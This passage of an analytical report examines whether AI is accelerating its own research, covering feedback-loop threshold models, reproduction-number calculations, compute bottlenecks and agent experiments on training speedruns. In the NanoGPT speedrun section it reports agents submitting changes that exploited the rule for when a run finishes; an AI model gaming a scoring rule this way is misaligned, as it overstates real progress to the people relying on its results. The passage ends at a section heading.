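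The three-year forecast depends less on acceleration than it may seem to. A constant eightfold speed-up would produce eight years of software progress in one year, or four years of total progress. A sixfold speed-up would be enough for three years of total progress, and the range they chose implies a probability of about 60% that the speed-up is at least that large. At their median values, each doubling at first takes only about 3% less time than the last, and the difference shrinks as r falls. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the sudden increase in research labour when AI takes over. Fitting ten years of progress into one is a better test of the feedback loop, because r would have to stay high for many doublings.

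It would also require software to start far below its limit. Davidson and Houlden put that limit at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the first fully automated system, so training could become between a million and ten million billion times more efficient. They reached this range in two stages, using the human brain as a reference point. In the first, they estimated that a person's learning up to age 30 takes about 10^24 computing operations. If training the first such AI system needs 10^28, it could become 10,000 times (4 orders of magnitude) more efficient before it matched human learning. They widened this to 2 to 6 orders of magnitude to reflect the uncertainty.

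Davidson and Houlden then added 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for improvements beyond the brain. People have limited time to learn, spend much of it on things irrelevant to their work, and often learn from poor material. Signals in the brain are slow, and people have to share ideas through language, whereas AI systems might exchange their internal states directly. They guessed how large a gain each difference would allow and multiplied the guesses. The high end came to 14 orders of magnitude, which they lowered to 10 in case some of the gains overlapped.

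How far software can improve before it reaches a ceiling is the most speculative part of the forecast. The largest improvement in training efficiency Davidson and Houlden could find in the historical record was about a hundredfold over three years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, another 2025 analysis, suggests that a software explosion starting from a GPT-6-level model could bring a 100,000-fold gain, slightly below the bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range. In a discussion of the LessWrong version of their paper, one of them agreed that the range should be much wider, which would make extremely large explosions more likely. But if r is already below one, a more distant ceiling would matter little, because progress would slow long before reaching it.

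## A test for self-sustaining acceleration, and how close 2026 comes to it

The estimates of r apply to a laboratory where AI does all the research, and no laboratory had reached that point in 2026. People still set the priorities and did part of the work, so a better model added less to research than it would under full automation. Cunningham and colleagues built a test that accounts for partial automation and applied it using public figures. They roughly estimated that the feedback was a little over half as strong as self-sustaining acceleration requires, and they thought it was getting stronger.

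### Two ways that better algorithms affect research

The test starts from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, the model treats algorithmic efficiency, A, as a stock that researchers add to. The amount they add each year depends on the number of researchers and the current size of A. A larger A can raise yearly additions, because new methods build on old ones, or lower them, because the easiest discoveries are gone. The elasticity of yearly additions with respect to A measures the net effect.

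If this elasticity is below one, progress slows unless more researchers join. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the measured values are well below one, and those industries have needed more and more researchers to keep a steady pace. Historical estimates for software and AI algorithms are also below one.

AI research has a second route. Better algorithms produce a more capable model, and that model helps to find the next algorithms. The strength of this route is the product of the elasticities of its two steps, and it adds to the direct effect. Self-sustaining acceleration requires that

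(direct effect of A on new improvements) + (effect of ability on new improvements × effect of A on ability) > 1

Suppose the direct effect is 0.3 and the route through ability contributes 0.39. A 1% rise in efficiency then raises yearly additions to efficiency by 0.69%. Because additions grow by a smaller percentage than efficiency itself, the growth rate falls. For the growth rate to rise, the route through ability would have to contribute more than 0.7.

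Nobody knows how strongly AI ability affects the discovery of new algorithms. To get closer to something measurable, Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, experiment compute and the inference compute used for research into one quantity, research effort. They assume that all three inputs run into the same difficulties as algorithms improve, so that past data on human researchers also apply to AI ones. The condition can then be rearranged as a product:

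(return to research) × (response of research effort to ability) × (response of ability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1

The return to research is the elasticity of new improvements with respect to effort, divided by one minus the direct effect. It is the same quantity as r, except that effort now includes computing power. In the example, if 1% more effort yields 0.7% more improvements, the return is 0.7/(1 − 0.3), or 1. The other two factors together give the percentage by which research effort rises when algorithms become 1% more efficient. The ability route contributes 0.39, so this figure is 0.39/0.7, or 0.56. Because the return is 1, the product of all three factors is also 0.56.

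This test reduces to Eth and Davidson's in their simplest case, where effort rises by 1% for each 1% gain in efficiency. The last two factors then multiply to one, leaving only the requirement that r exceed one. With partial automation, r has to be higher because each gain in efficiency raises effort by less.

### What the figures for 2026 give

The return to research, like r, is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume efficiency tripled each year, the usual estimate for pretraining. The growth rate of effort is the average growth rate of its inputs, weighted by how much laboratories spend on each. Staff numbers and computing power for experiments had also both been roughly tripling each year, so the return comes out at 1.

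Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate how much ability rises with algorithmic efficiency. Epoch AI sets the index's scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. Across past models, the score rises by about 4.5 points each time training compute doubles (6.5 points per factor of e). Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same amount, because it also doubles effective compute. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon.

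There is almost no evidence on the remaining quantity, the response of research effort to ability, but we can calculate how large it would have to be to meet the condition. With a return of 1 and a slope of 6.5, the threshold is 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort for each index point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

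Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with the change since February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. There was then no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in the spring of 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift from Claude at about fourfold. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is ln(4)/16, or about 9% per point. Multiplying by 6.5 gives a loop strength of 0.56. Reaching the threshold over the same 16 points would have required research effort to grow almost twelvefold.

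### How easily the answer changes

Two of the authors call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR and describe it as a first draft. Small changes to the inputs can reverse the result.

If the return to research is 2, the threshold falls to about 8% per point, so 9% is enough. A return of 2 is within the range of published estimates. Some researchers estimate that the efficiency of the whole training process grows tenfold a year, which implies a return of 2.1 if effort still triples each year. One estimate of r for language models was 1.89.

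The return could also be lower than 1. Cunningham and colleagues exclude growth in inference compute for research from their effort figure, because they think this compute was still a small part of spending. If it took a tenth of the research budget and grew a hundredfold in a year, while efficiency still tripled, effort would have grown more than fourfold, the return would be about 0.76, and the threshold would rise to 20%.

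Spreading the gain evenly over 16 points is another weak assumption. Moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so the latest points are probably worth more than the average. If AI added nothing over the first seven points and the whole fourfold gain came in the last nine, the gain would be 15% per point, which just reaches the threshold. METR researcher Kwa (2026) cites Anthropic figures showing that code output per person was 2.5 times its earlier level at the end of 2025 and eight times that earlier level by the second quarter of 2026. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, but the timing is some evidence of a late rise.

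The fourfold figure is probably too high. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely that these staff did. Even an accurate figure would cover only people's work, while research effort also includes computing power, which AI tools don't multiply. Kwa uses a rule of thumb in which the overall speed-up is the uplift in labour raised to the power 0.55, so researchers who become 2.83 times as productive speed up research by a factor of 1.77. A fourfold uplift speeds it up by a factor of 2.1, or about 5% per index point. Cunningham and colleagues also say that the effect on research should be smaller than the uplift, but their calculation doesn't correct for this.

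| Assumptions | Gain in effort per index point | Threshold | Strength of the loop (threshold: 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published calibration | 8.7% | 15.4% | 0.56 |
| Return to research of 2 | 8.7% | 7.7% | 1.13 |
| All of the gain in the last nine points | 15.4% | 15.4% | 1.00 |
| Uplift applies only to labour | 4.8% | 15.4% | 0.31 |
| Labour only, return of 2 | 4.8% | 7.7% | 0.62 |
| Labour only, return of 2, last nine points | 8.5% | 7.7% | 1.10 |

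The correction for labour is better justified than the other changes because it follows from what the condition measures. With this correction, the loop passes only if there is both a high return and a late rise. These could both hold, but the result also depends on accepting the staff's own estimate of their uplift without adjustment.

Spending offers another way to estimate the gain per point. If a laboratory buys the mix of inputs that yields the most research for its money, each input's share of spending equals its elasticity. Research from 2023 implies that one index point is worth as much as 15% to 30% more inference compute. Multiplying this figure by inference's share of the research budget gives the gain in effort per point. Inference would need to take about half the budget to reach the 15% threshold if a point is worth 30% more compute, and even the whole budget would fall slightly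 short if it is worth 15% more. Cunningham and colleagues thought the actual share was probably low, so this method suggests a gain well under 9%. But the 2023 figures predate modern agents, and a company that has only recently acquired useful agents may spend far less on them than they are worth.

The threshold is high given how fast the index has been rising. Epoch AI's page *Claude Opus 4.5* lists that model, from November 2025, at 152 points and the best model tracked at 173. For the loop to have passed the test over those 21 points, better AI would have had to multiply research effort about 25-fold if the return is 1, or about fivefold if it is 2.

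### The slope of 6.5 and the loops left out

The slope depends on the units of the index. If Epoch AI rescaled the index to double every gap between models, the slope would become 13 and the gain per point would halve. Their product would stay the same, so the choice of scale doesn't affect whether the loop crosses the threshold.

The index's coverage is a bigger concern. Epoch AI warns that a specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own field. If AI became much better at research but improved little elsewhere, effort would rise much more per index point, and the average gain per point from earlier models would understate the increase. Scores also shift slightly as Epoch AI adds benchmarks, so comparisons between models one point apart are unreliable.

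The slope also assumes that better algorithms are as good as more training compute. Gundlach and colleagues' finding that much algorithmic progress depends on scale casts doubt on this. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case in which ability equals T times the smaller of A and T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises ability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing. With fixed compute, better algorithms would stop raising ability once A reached T, and the strength of the loop would drop to zero.

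They also suggest why real research might avoid this problem. Laboratories may have found algorithms that suit large scales because they kept getting larger computers. If computing power stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university researchers already do.

The calibration also has an omission that understates the feedback, however, because it counts the benefit of smarter models but not of cheaper ones. Better inference algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, which can then improve both inference and training. This second loop adds to the main one, so a main loop of 0.56 could still produce self-sustaining acceleration if the inference loop contributed another 0.44. Cunningham and colleagues think the inference loop is weak now, because in experiments the returns to running agents for longer fell off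 quickly.

The calibration also leaves out revenue, which pays for more chips and data. Passing the test would show only that progress was accelerating at that moment. The acceleration could be temporary, or confined to the narrow abilities that AI research needs.

### What laboratories could measure

The most useful missing measurement is how much a given gain in AI ability increases research effort. Uplift studies usually compare people with and without AI, but the test needs a comparison between a better model and a slightly worse one. Cunningham and colleagues ask for randomised trials that measure the benefit of extra ability. They also want to know how well AI systems do on a laboratory's real training problems, how much progress each dollar produces when spent on agents, people or mixed teams, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

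To estimate the return to research, outsiders need the training compute of models released since 2024 and a breakdown of research budgets over time into staff, experiments and inference. No public figures covered spending on inference for research. Total research spending could replace the breakdown if each company also published an index of its input prices, since computing gets cheaper while salaries don't. Staff numbers would be more useful if companies separated researchers from engineers and senior people from junior ones.

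How well labour can replace compute for experiments also matters, because it determines how soon better AI stops adding to research effort. The cleanest test would be to randomly assign teams different amounts of labour and compute, but this would be expensive. Using AI labour instead of human labour would cost less. A company could spend even less by asking its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

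Companies have some of this information but also a commercial reason to withhold it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. The main estimate, that progress had doubled in speed, was made public, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times according to Mowshowitz. But the rate of progress is not one of the three factors, and a separate mathematical model shows why it is a poor guide to them.

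### A reproduction number for improvements

Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by its reproduction number, the average number of people each patient infects. Above one, the outbreak grows. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, applies the same idea to improvements in AI. The reproduction number is χa/σ, and small gains build on themselves from one development cycle to the next when it exceeds one. Its symbols describe what happens when AI's research ability, x, rises slightly:

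- a, the recursive gain, is how strongly the rise would increase later research productivity if nothing got in the way.
- χ (chi), the operational closure, is the fraction of that benefit, between 0 and 1, that survives testing, review, training and deployment and reaches the next system.
- σ (sigma), the hardness of the frontier, is how strongly the same rise reduces research productivity because the remaining improvements are harder to find.

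If a is 3, χ is 0.5 and σ is 1, the number is 1.5. A rise of 0.01 in x then increases research productivity by 1.5% through better AI and reduces it by 1% through harder problems.

Operational closure is different from autonomy. A laboratory with many people in the loop can have high closure if they check and adopt AI's contributions efficiently, while a fully autonomous agent can have low closure if most of its work fails evaluation. Closure can also fall as output grows, because capacity for review and experiments is limited. This is another reason to be cautious about a fourfold uplift, which measures how much work people think they get done, not how much of that work improves the next model.

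Burtsev notes that Cunningham and colleagues independently arrived at a closely related condition. The two conditions coincide if x is the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency. Hardness is then one minus the direct effect of A, and the realised gain, χa, is the effect that runs through ability. In the example at the start, hardness is 0.7 and the realised gain is 0.39, which gives a reproduction number of 0.56. Burtsev doesn't estimate a, χ or σ from data, so of the two, only Cunningham and colleagues' published calibration gives a figure for 2026. Burtsev adds an account of how fast amplification would be, how long it could last, and what happens when laboratories learn from each other.

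### Why fast progress proves little

In this model, more money, staff or computing power speeds up research without changing the reproduction number, because researchers find improvements sooner but also reach the harder problems sooner. A laboratory can therefore make very rapid progress with a reproduction number below one. Kwa estimates that the yearly tripling of computing power would multiply the inputs to research by about 1.6 a year even if AI's help never increased.

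A new technique can have a similar effect. Epoch AI found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved two to three times as fast as other models. The invention of reasoning models would explain the change in trend whether or not AI had helped to invent them.

The reverse can happen too, with amplification under way and no visible acceleration. To see how slowly it may start, imagine a laboratory that gets slightly ahead of the path it would otherwise have followed. The lead grows at a yearly rate λ, which satisfies

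λ + vσ = vσR × e^(−λτ)

where R is the reproduction number, v the speed of progress, and τ (tau) the time an improvement takes to come back as better research. If R is 1.05, τ is six months and vσ is 1 per year, the lead grows by about 3% a year and takes around two decades to double. Benchmark scores would not reveal growth as slow as that.

Even with a higher reproduction number, the development cycle limits how fast the lead can grow. As research gets faster, λ approaches ln(R)/τ but never exceeds it. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, the limit is 0.81 a year, which means the lead grows at most 1.5-fold per cycle, or 2.25-fold per year. If vσ is 1 per year, λ is 0.29. Making research ten times as fast raises λ to 0.68, and making it a hundred times as fast raises λ to about 0.80. To get past 0.81, the laboratory would have to shorten the cycle or raise the reproduction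 number.

These rates apply to the lead, not to overall ability, which can grow much faster or slower. But they are a reason to pay attention to the time between an improvement and its use in research. A company that gives its researchers a new model months before release has a shorter cycle than its release dates suggest.

### How long amplification could last

A reproduction number above one may not stay above one. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, likewise warns that gains over a few generations do not imply sustained acceleration. In Burtsev's simplest model of the limit, x = 0 is today's ability and x = 1 is the most that the current research approach can achieve. Hardness is 2/(1 − x), so it starts at 2, reaches 4 halfway to the limit, and grows without bound as x approaches 1.

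If the realised gain is 4, the reproduction number is 4 divided by the hardness, or 2(1 − x). It falls from 2 at x = 0 to 1.5 at x = 0.25 and 1 at x = 0.5. After that, ability keeps rising, but each gain adds more difficulty than it makes up for.

A new approach could raise the limit. If researchers at x = 0.5 found an architecture that raised the maximum from 1 to 2, hardness would fall from 4 to about 1.3 and the reproduction number would rise from 1 to 3. Amplification would resume and last until x reached 1.5. Progress could consist of several such episodes, each ending as the opportunities of one approach run out. Discovering new approaches is therefore important for whether amplification continues, and it is the kind of work at which AI was weakest in 2026.

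In a fuller set of simulations, Burtsev lets operational closure rise with ability (x), from 0.5 at x = 0 towards 1. Each improvement cycle takes six months. Burtsev places artificial general intelligence, meaning broad competence across a chosen set of tasks, at x = 0.5 and superintelligence at x = 0.8. Without feedback, reaching artificial general intelligence would take 24 years, a figure chosen to match a survey of experts.

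| Recursive gain, a | Where the reproduction number exceeds one | Years to general intelligence | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | Never | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | x from about 0.11 to 0.30 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | From the start to about 0.67 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | From the start to about 0.87 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Burtsev chose the gains to produce different kinds of behaviour, and no measurement yet shows which row is closest to reality, so the years are not forecasts. They are more useful for comparing rows. With a gain of 0.5, improvements never amplify, yet feedback still shortens the time to superintelligence from 96 years to 74. With a gain of 3, the reproduction number peaks at only about 1.06 and drops below one well before general intelligence, but the time falls from 96 years to 25. Feedback can therefore matter a great deal even in a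 system that fails the test for self-sustaining acceleration.

Feedback also shortens the later stage more than the earlier one. As the gain rises from 3 to 15, the time to general intelligence falls to about a third, and the time from there to superintelligence falls to about a twenty-fifth. Early progress might therefore give little warning of how quickly the later stage would go.

### How laboratories can cross the threshold together

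An improvement at one laboratory can raise productivity at another, because laboratories read each other's papers, hire each other's staff, and use the same software and sometimes the same models. Burtsev represents this with a matrix in which each entry measures how much one laboratory's gains reproduce at another, or at the same laboratory in the next cycle. The group's reproduction number is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, the factor by which gains eventually multiply as they circulate.

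Suppose two laboratories each reproduce 0.7 of their own gains and 0.4 of the other's in every cycle. Alone, either laboratory would see a gain of 1 shrink to 0.7 and then to 0.49. Together, if the first laboratory makes a gain of 1, a cycle later it has 0.7 and the second has 0.4, for a total of 1.1. In the next cycle, the first has 0.65 (0.49 from its own work and 0.16 returning from the second) and the second has 0.56, for a total of 1.21. The group's reproduction number is therefore 1.1, although each laboratory's own number is only 0.7.

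The benefits have to flow in both directions. If the second laboratory learned from the first but gave nothing back, the group's number would be 0.7 and every gain would die out. Two laboratories with numbers of 0.7 reach the threshold when their two transfer rates multiply to 0.09, so 0.3 each way is enough.

Burtsev simulates three arrangements of this kind:

- In a closed system, the leading laboratory has a reproduction number of exactly one, shares little and completes a cycle in 0.3 years.
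- In an open system, every laboratory is below one, but improvements pass easily between them.
- In a global competition, rival blocs put in 50% more effort than the open system does but exchange improvements less readily and take a year per cycle.

The competing blocs reach general intelligence first, after 9.0 years, compared with 9.8 for the open system and 10.4 for the closed laboratories. But the open system gets from there to superintelligence fastest, in 2.8 years, compared with 4.5 for the blocs and 6.1 for the laboratories. These times show that a group with less research effort can have stronger feedback, but not how much openness alone contributes, because all the settings are invented and differ in several respects at once.

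This affects how to read evidence from a single company, because Anthropic's own loop could be below the threshold while the industry as a whole was above it. However, adding transfers between companies to the published calibration would count some of them twice, because its estimate of algorithmic progress comes from models across the industry, which already benefited from shared ideas. Secrecy would tend to weaken the joint loop, and Anthropic's redactions had that purpose. Staff moves between companies and sales of models to competitors have the opposite effect.

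## Experiments in which AI agents improve AI training unaided

The published calibration of the feedback loop relies on Anthropic staff's opinions of how much AI helps their work. A few public experiments have instead given an AI agent training code, a score to improve and chips, and measured how much faster training became. In 2026, agents found real improvements, even in code that experts had been tuning for almost two years. Most of the improvements were small, and the agents soon found few new ones.

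### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026 Karpathy gave a coding agent the training code for nanochat, a small open-source language model, and let it run for two days. The agent edited the code, trained a 12-layer model for about five minutes, kept the edit if the model got better at predicting text, and started again. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements.

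Karpathy then applied the changes to a 24-layer model and measured its "time to GPT-2", the time eight H100 chips take to train a model that beats GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on a set of 22 tests. Karpathy's *Leaderboard* (2026) reports that this time fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The changes carried over to the larger model, which matters because laboratories can't afford to test most ideas at full size.

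Earlier entries, which Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025) lists, show what people had achieved on the same measure in the preceding weeks:

| Main change | Hours before | Hours after | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-precision arithmetic | 3.04 | 2.91 | 4% |
| Larger batches of training text | 2.91 | 2.76 | 5% |
| A different dataset | 2.76 | 2.02 | 27% |
| About 20 changes by the agent | 2.02 | 1.80 | 11% |

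The agent's changes saved more time than two of the three human changes, but less than half as much as the third, a new dataset. Karpathy had tried several other datasets without success before another contributor found the one that worked. The agent could not have found it, because its job was to edit the training code.

The agent's changes were also fairly routine, including new constants for the optimiser (the routine that adjusts a model's weights during training), an extra multiplier and even a different random seed. Karpathy said they were real improvements but not "novel, ground-breaking 'research' (yet)". Some critics thought autoresearch had merely rediscovered AutoML, an older family of methods that automatically search for good settings and network designs. Karpathy replied that an agent can write any code it likes and learn from its earlier experiments. A second round gave this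 reply some support. Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in a similar public project, and it cut the time to 1.65 hours, partly by adding new components to the network, though people had devised those components first.

As Kahn points out, the agent was tuning a much smaller model, not improving itself. The smaller model had only 630 lines of code, while the code for a frontier model is orders of magnitude longer. Karpathy expects every frontier laboratory to do the same at full scale, with many agents tuning small models and applying the best ideas to larger ones. He calls the remaining work "just engineering".

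### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve comes closer to self-improvement, because it uses Gemini models to speed up the training of Gemini. The models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and an evolutionary algorithm picks which versions to develop further.

Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication, which made an important kernel (a low-level routine that runs on the chips) 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. A 23% speedup reduces a kernel's running time by 19%, so a 1% saving overall implies that this kernel had taken up only about 5% of training time. Even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. At the threefold yearly growth in efficiency that Cunningham and colleagues assume, laboratories gain 1% about every three days. The saving in labour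 may have mattered more, since kernel work that used to take experts weeks now took days of automated experiments.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described a wider range of uses. By then Google regularly used the system to improve the design of its next generation of AI chips. AlphaEvolve also took two days to find better rules for deciding what a computer should keep in fast memory, a job that had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Google chose which successes to publicise, so these examples don't show how often AlphaEvolve fails. Klarna's gain was probably so much larger than Gemini's 1% because Google's engineers had already tuned Gemini heavily, leaving less room for improvement.

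### Agents against people on the same budget

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to less than a minute and a half. The contest is a good place to compare agents with people because contestants found the easy improvements long ago and there is a record of how much effort human progress takes.

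METR (2026) used the contest to introduce the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

METR first estimated the cost of human progress. Two leading contestants said in interviews that they had spent 142 hours on six records that added up to a 9.8% improvement, or about 14 hours for each 1%. Most of that time went into ideas that failed. METR also had an AI model estimate the effort behind every record, corrected those estimates using the interviews, and arrived at about 16 hours for each 1%. At $150 an hour, that is roughly $2,500 for each 1%.

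METR then let six models work alone, starting from a record set in March 2026. Each had up to five days, 32 chips and a budget of $10,000, including the cost of the chips. Training times vary by chance, so METR ran each claimed improvement at least 40 more times. All the progress that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had claimed was noise. The other four models had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster, with a horizon of $2,300, and Claude Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster, with a horizon of $3,300.

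Opus 4.8 achieved a speed-up of 1.3% for $3,300, about as much as a person would achieve in 22 hours. The other $6,700 of the $10,000 spent added almost nothing. At METR's rate, people would have achieved about 4% with the full $10,000. METR estimated that all human work on the contest cost about $250,000 and concluded that agents working alone had so far contributed little to the contest's progress.

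The dollar figures are rough. If people need only $1,000 for each 1%, the horizon for Opus 4.8 falls to $120, and if they need $10,000, it rises to $14,400. The starting code already contained some improvements by AI, which left less for the agents to find. The agents also spent 70% to 90% of their money on experiments, many of them probably wasteful, but METR thinks a more economical set-up would not change the horizons much, because the agents' progress levels off so sharply.

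The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the changes and would have accepted about 60% of the speed-up from Opus 4.8 and 50% of that from GPT-5.5. Some of the rejected changes exploited the rule for when a run finishes, for example by ending training as soon as the model first reached the target. The best change overall was a faster way of loading data, which GPT-5.5 found by studying its own training logs. The maintainer described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models.

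Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a much larger effort, in a branch of the speedrun contest where entrants may change only the optimiser and a few related settings, and try to reach the target in as few training steps as possible. Over two weeks, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex carried out about 10,000 training runs, using 14,000 hours of chip time. Claude reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990.

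The agents needed a lot of help. Staff stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check on progress but sometimes to restart an agent or enforce the rules. Claude kept stopping to ask for directions, despite instructions to carry on, and Codex could spend hours retuning the same settings. The agents also depended on human ideas. In one round, Prime Intellect accepted only new ideas, and neither agent beat the baseline. The record-breaking solution was built around Contra-Muon, a method a human contestant had published. Claude found it only because a restart prompted it to check the latest entries.

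### Why the agents run out of improvements

METR found that each 1% improvement in the record took people about as much work when it stood at a minute and a half as when it stood at three minutes. The agents' returns, by contrast, fell within days.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, offer an explanation. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. A person can reach every apple but picks slowly, while a robot is quick and cheap but can reach only the lower branches. A low apple is simply an improvement that the agent is able to find. The share of apples left on the tree is

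λe^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H x_H)

where λ is the share within the agent's reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds the apples it can reach. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can.

Suppose an agent can reach 20% of the apples and finds those ten times as fast as a person with the same budget. If r_H is 0.1 and r_A is 1 per $1,000, they pick the following shares of a full tree:

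| Amount spent | People alone | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 9.5% | 12.6% |
| $2,000 | 18.1% | 17.3% |
| $5,000 | 39.3% | 19.9% |
| $10,000 | 63.2% | 20.0% |

The agent's expenditure horizon here is about $1,840. Running it for twice as long doesn't double the gains, because the second $1,000 adds only 4.7 percentage points. With a large budget, the best plan is to spend about $810 on the agent and the rest on people. The agent's work then gives the project a lasting one-time gain, but it doesn't speed up later progress, because people go on finding the remaining improvements at the same percentage rate as before.

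A more capable model can reach higher branches, so it brings another jump. Whether the jumps grow depends on how many apples each new branch holds. If a model reaches 10 cm higher than its predecessor on a tree with three apples per centimetre, it can pick 30 new apples. If each apple adds 0.4 cm to the next model's reach, the next model gains 12 cm, and the one after that gains even more. With only two apples per centimetre, the next gains are 8 cm and 6.4 cm, and all the gains, including the first 10 cm, never total more than 50 cm. In this analogy, self-improvement sustains itself only if the number of apples per centimetre times the centimetres of reach each apple adds is greater than one.

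Muon, an optimiser that a person invented for the speedrun in 2024, is an example of an improvement that is hard to find. It cut training time by 21%, and developers have since used it to train models with a trillion parameters. Two of the improvements credited to AI systems on the speedrun's leaderboard each cut training time by about 1%, using standard techniques such as replacing slow loops with faster library routines.

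The experiments only partly fit the model. In METR's runs, the newer models kept gaining roughly the same amount each time their spending doubled, at least into the thousands of dollars. Returns diminished steeply, but without a fixed limit like the 20% in the example. Cunningham and Shetty also leave out the possibility that human discoveries create new work for agents. This seems to have happened at Prime Intellect, where the agents could tune Contra-Muon and combine it with other methods once somebody had invented it.

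### Growth spurts

An agent that never runs out of improvements could still hit a limit if it can improve only part of the training process. Cunningham and colleagues consider a process with two necessary parts whose computing costs add up, so that

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Here A is overall efficiency, A₁ is the efficiency of the part AI can't improve, and A₂ is the efficiency of the part it can.

Suppose a training run takes 100 hours, and AI can speed up the part that takes 80 of them. Suppose also that AI gets better at this very quickly, so the first model doubles the speed of that part, the second multiplies the new speed by 4, the third by 8 and the fourth by 16.

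| Model generation | Hours for the part AI improves | Hours for the other part | Total hours | Cut in the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80 | 20 | 100 | |
| 1 | 40 | 20 | 60 | 40% |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50% |
| 3 | 1.25 | 20 | 21.25 | 29% |
| 4 | 0.08 | 20 | 20.08 | 6% |

Progress accelerates over the first two generations and has almost stopped two generations later. By then AI is better than ever at its own part of the work, but that part has become too small to matter. Making AI's part 1% more efficient reduces the total by about 0.8% at the start, but by only 0.06% after the third generation.

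The spurt is even shorter if the part AI improves has little room for improvement. If all 80 hours were spent running kernels that were already 50% efficient, AI could at best halve that time, and the total would never fall below 60 hours. Most of AI training is probably not this close to a limit, since the computing power needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

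### Telling a spurt from a lasting acceleration

One reply is that AI will eventually speed up the other part too. If the third generation could also make the remaining 20 hours eight times as fast, the total would fall from 30 hours to 3.75, and the acceleration would continue. Research consists of many tasks, each with its own S-curve, so one spurt could begin as another ended. Cunningham and Shetty also expect overall progress to look smooth, because companies release new models often and keep improving the tools around them.

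Some evidence suggests that agents are getting better at improving AI training. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, both from August 2025, achieved nothing in METR's test, while models from the first half of 2026 found improvements that human experts had missed. But a computer can check the results of that test cheaply, whereas judging a new network architecture at full scale may require a training run that costs millions of dollars. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help less with this kind of work, and the failure of Prime Intellect's search for new ideas suggests that agents still struggle to invent things even when testing is cheap.

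Scores on a single component can't show whether the automation of AI research is in its steep phase. In the example, AI's part speeds up most in the fourth generation, when the total cost has nearly stopped falling. Laboratories would need to track the cost of the whole process and the share of it that AI still can't reduce. If that share keeps growing, the steep phase is ending.

Researchers could also start each new model from code that its predecessor had already improved as much as it could. METR started all six models from the same record, so its results show that newer models are better but not how much each could add to its predecessor's work. For acceleration to last, these additions would have to keep growing without new human ideas. Cunningham and Shetty's version of this condition is that each doubling of METR's time horizon must lead to more than one doubling in the next generation.

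The expenditure horizon would eventually stop being useful. It exists only because agents' returns fall faster than people's, so the two curves cross. If an agent kept its lead at every budget, the curves would not cross. METR says that if this held across all of frontier AI research, the work would count as automated by many definitions.

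## Whether a shortage of computing power would stop the acceleration

Even in METR's speedrun test, where models train in minutes, the agents spent most of their money on experiments, and experiments at a frontier laboratory can cost far more. Better AI gives the laboratory more and better researchers, but their work alone doesn't produce new chips. If every idea needs an expensive experiment, most of the extra researchers will be waiting for computers, and the feedback loop will stall.

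How serious a shortage of computing power would be depends on how well labour can replace experiment compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, give arguments on both sides. More thought can reduce the compute needed for experiments, because good researchers pick better ideas to test and design smaller tests to answer the same question. But they eventually have to try an idea in a training run that uses a lot of compute.

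### How far labour can replace experiments

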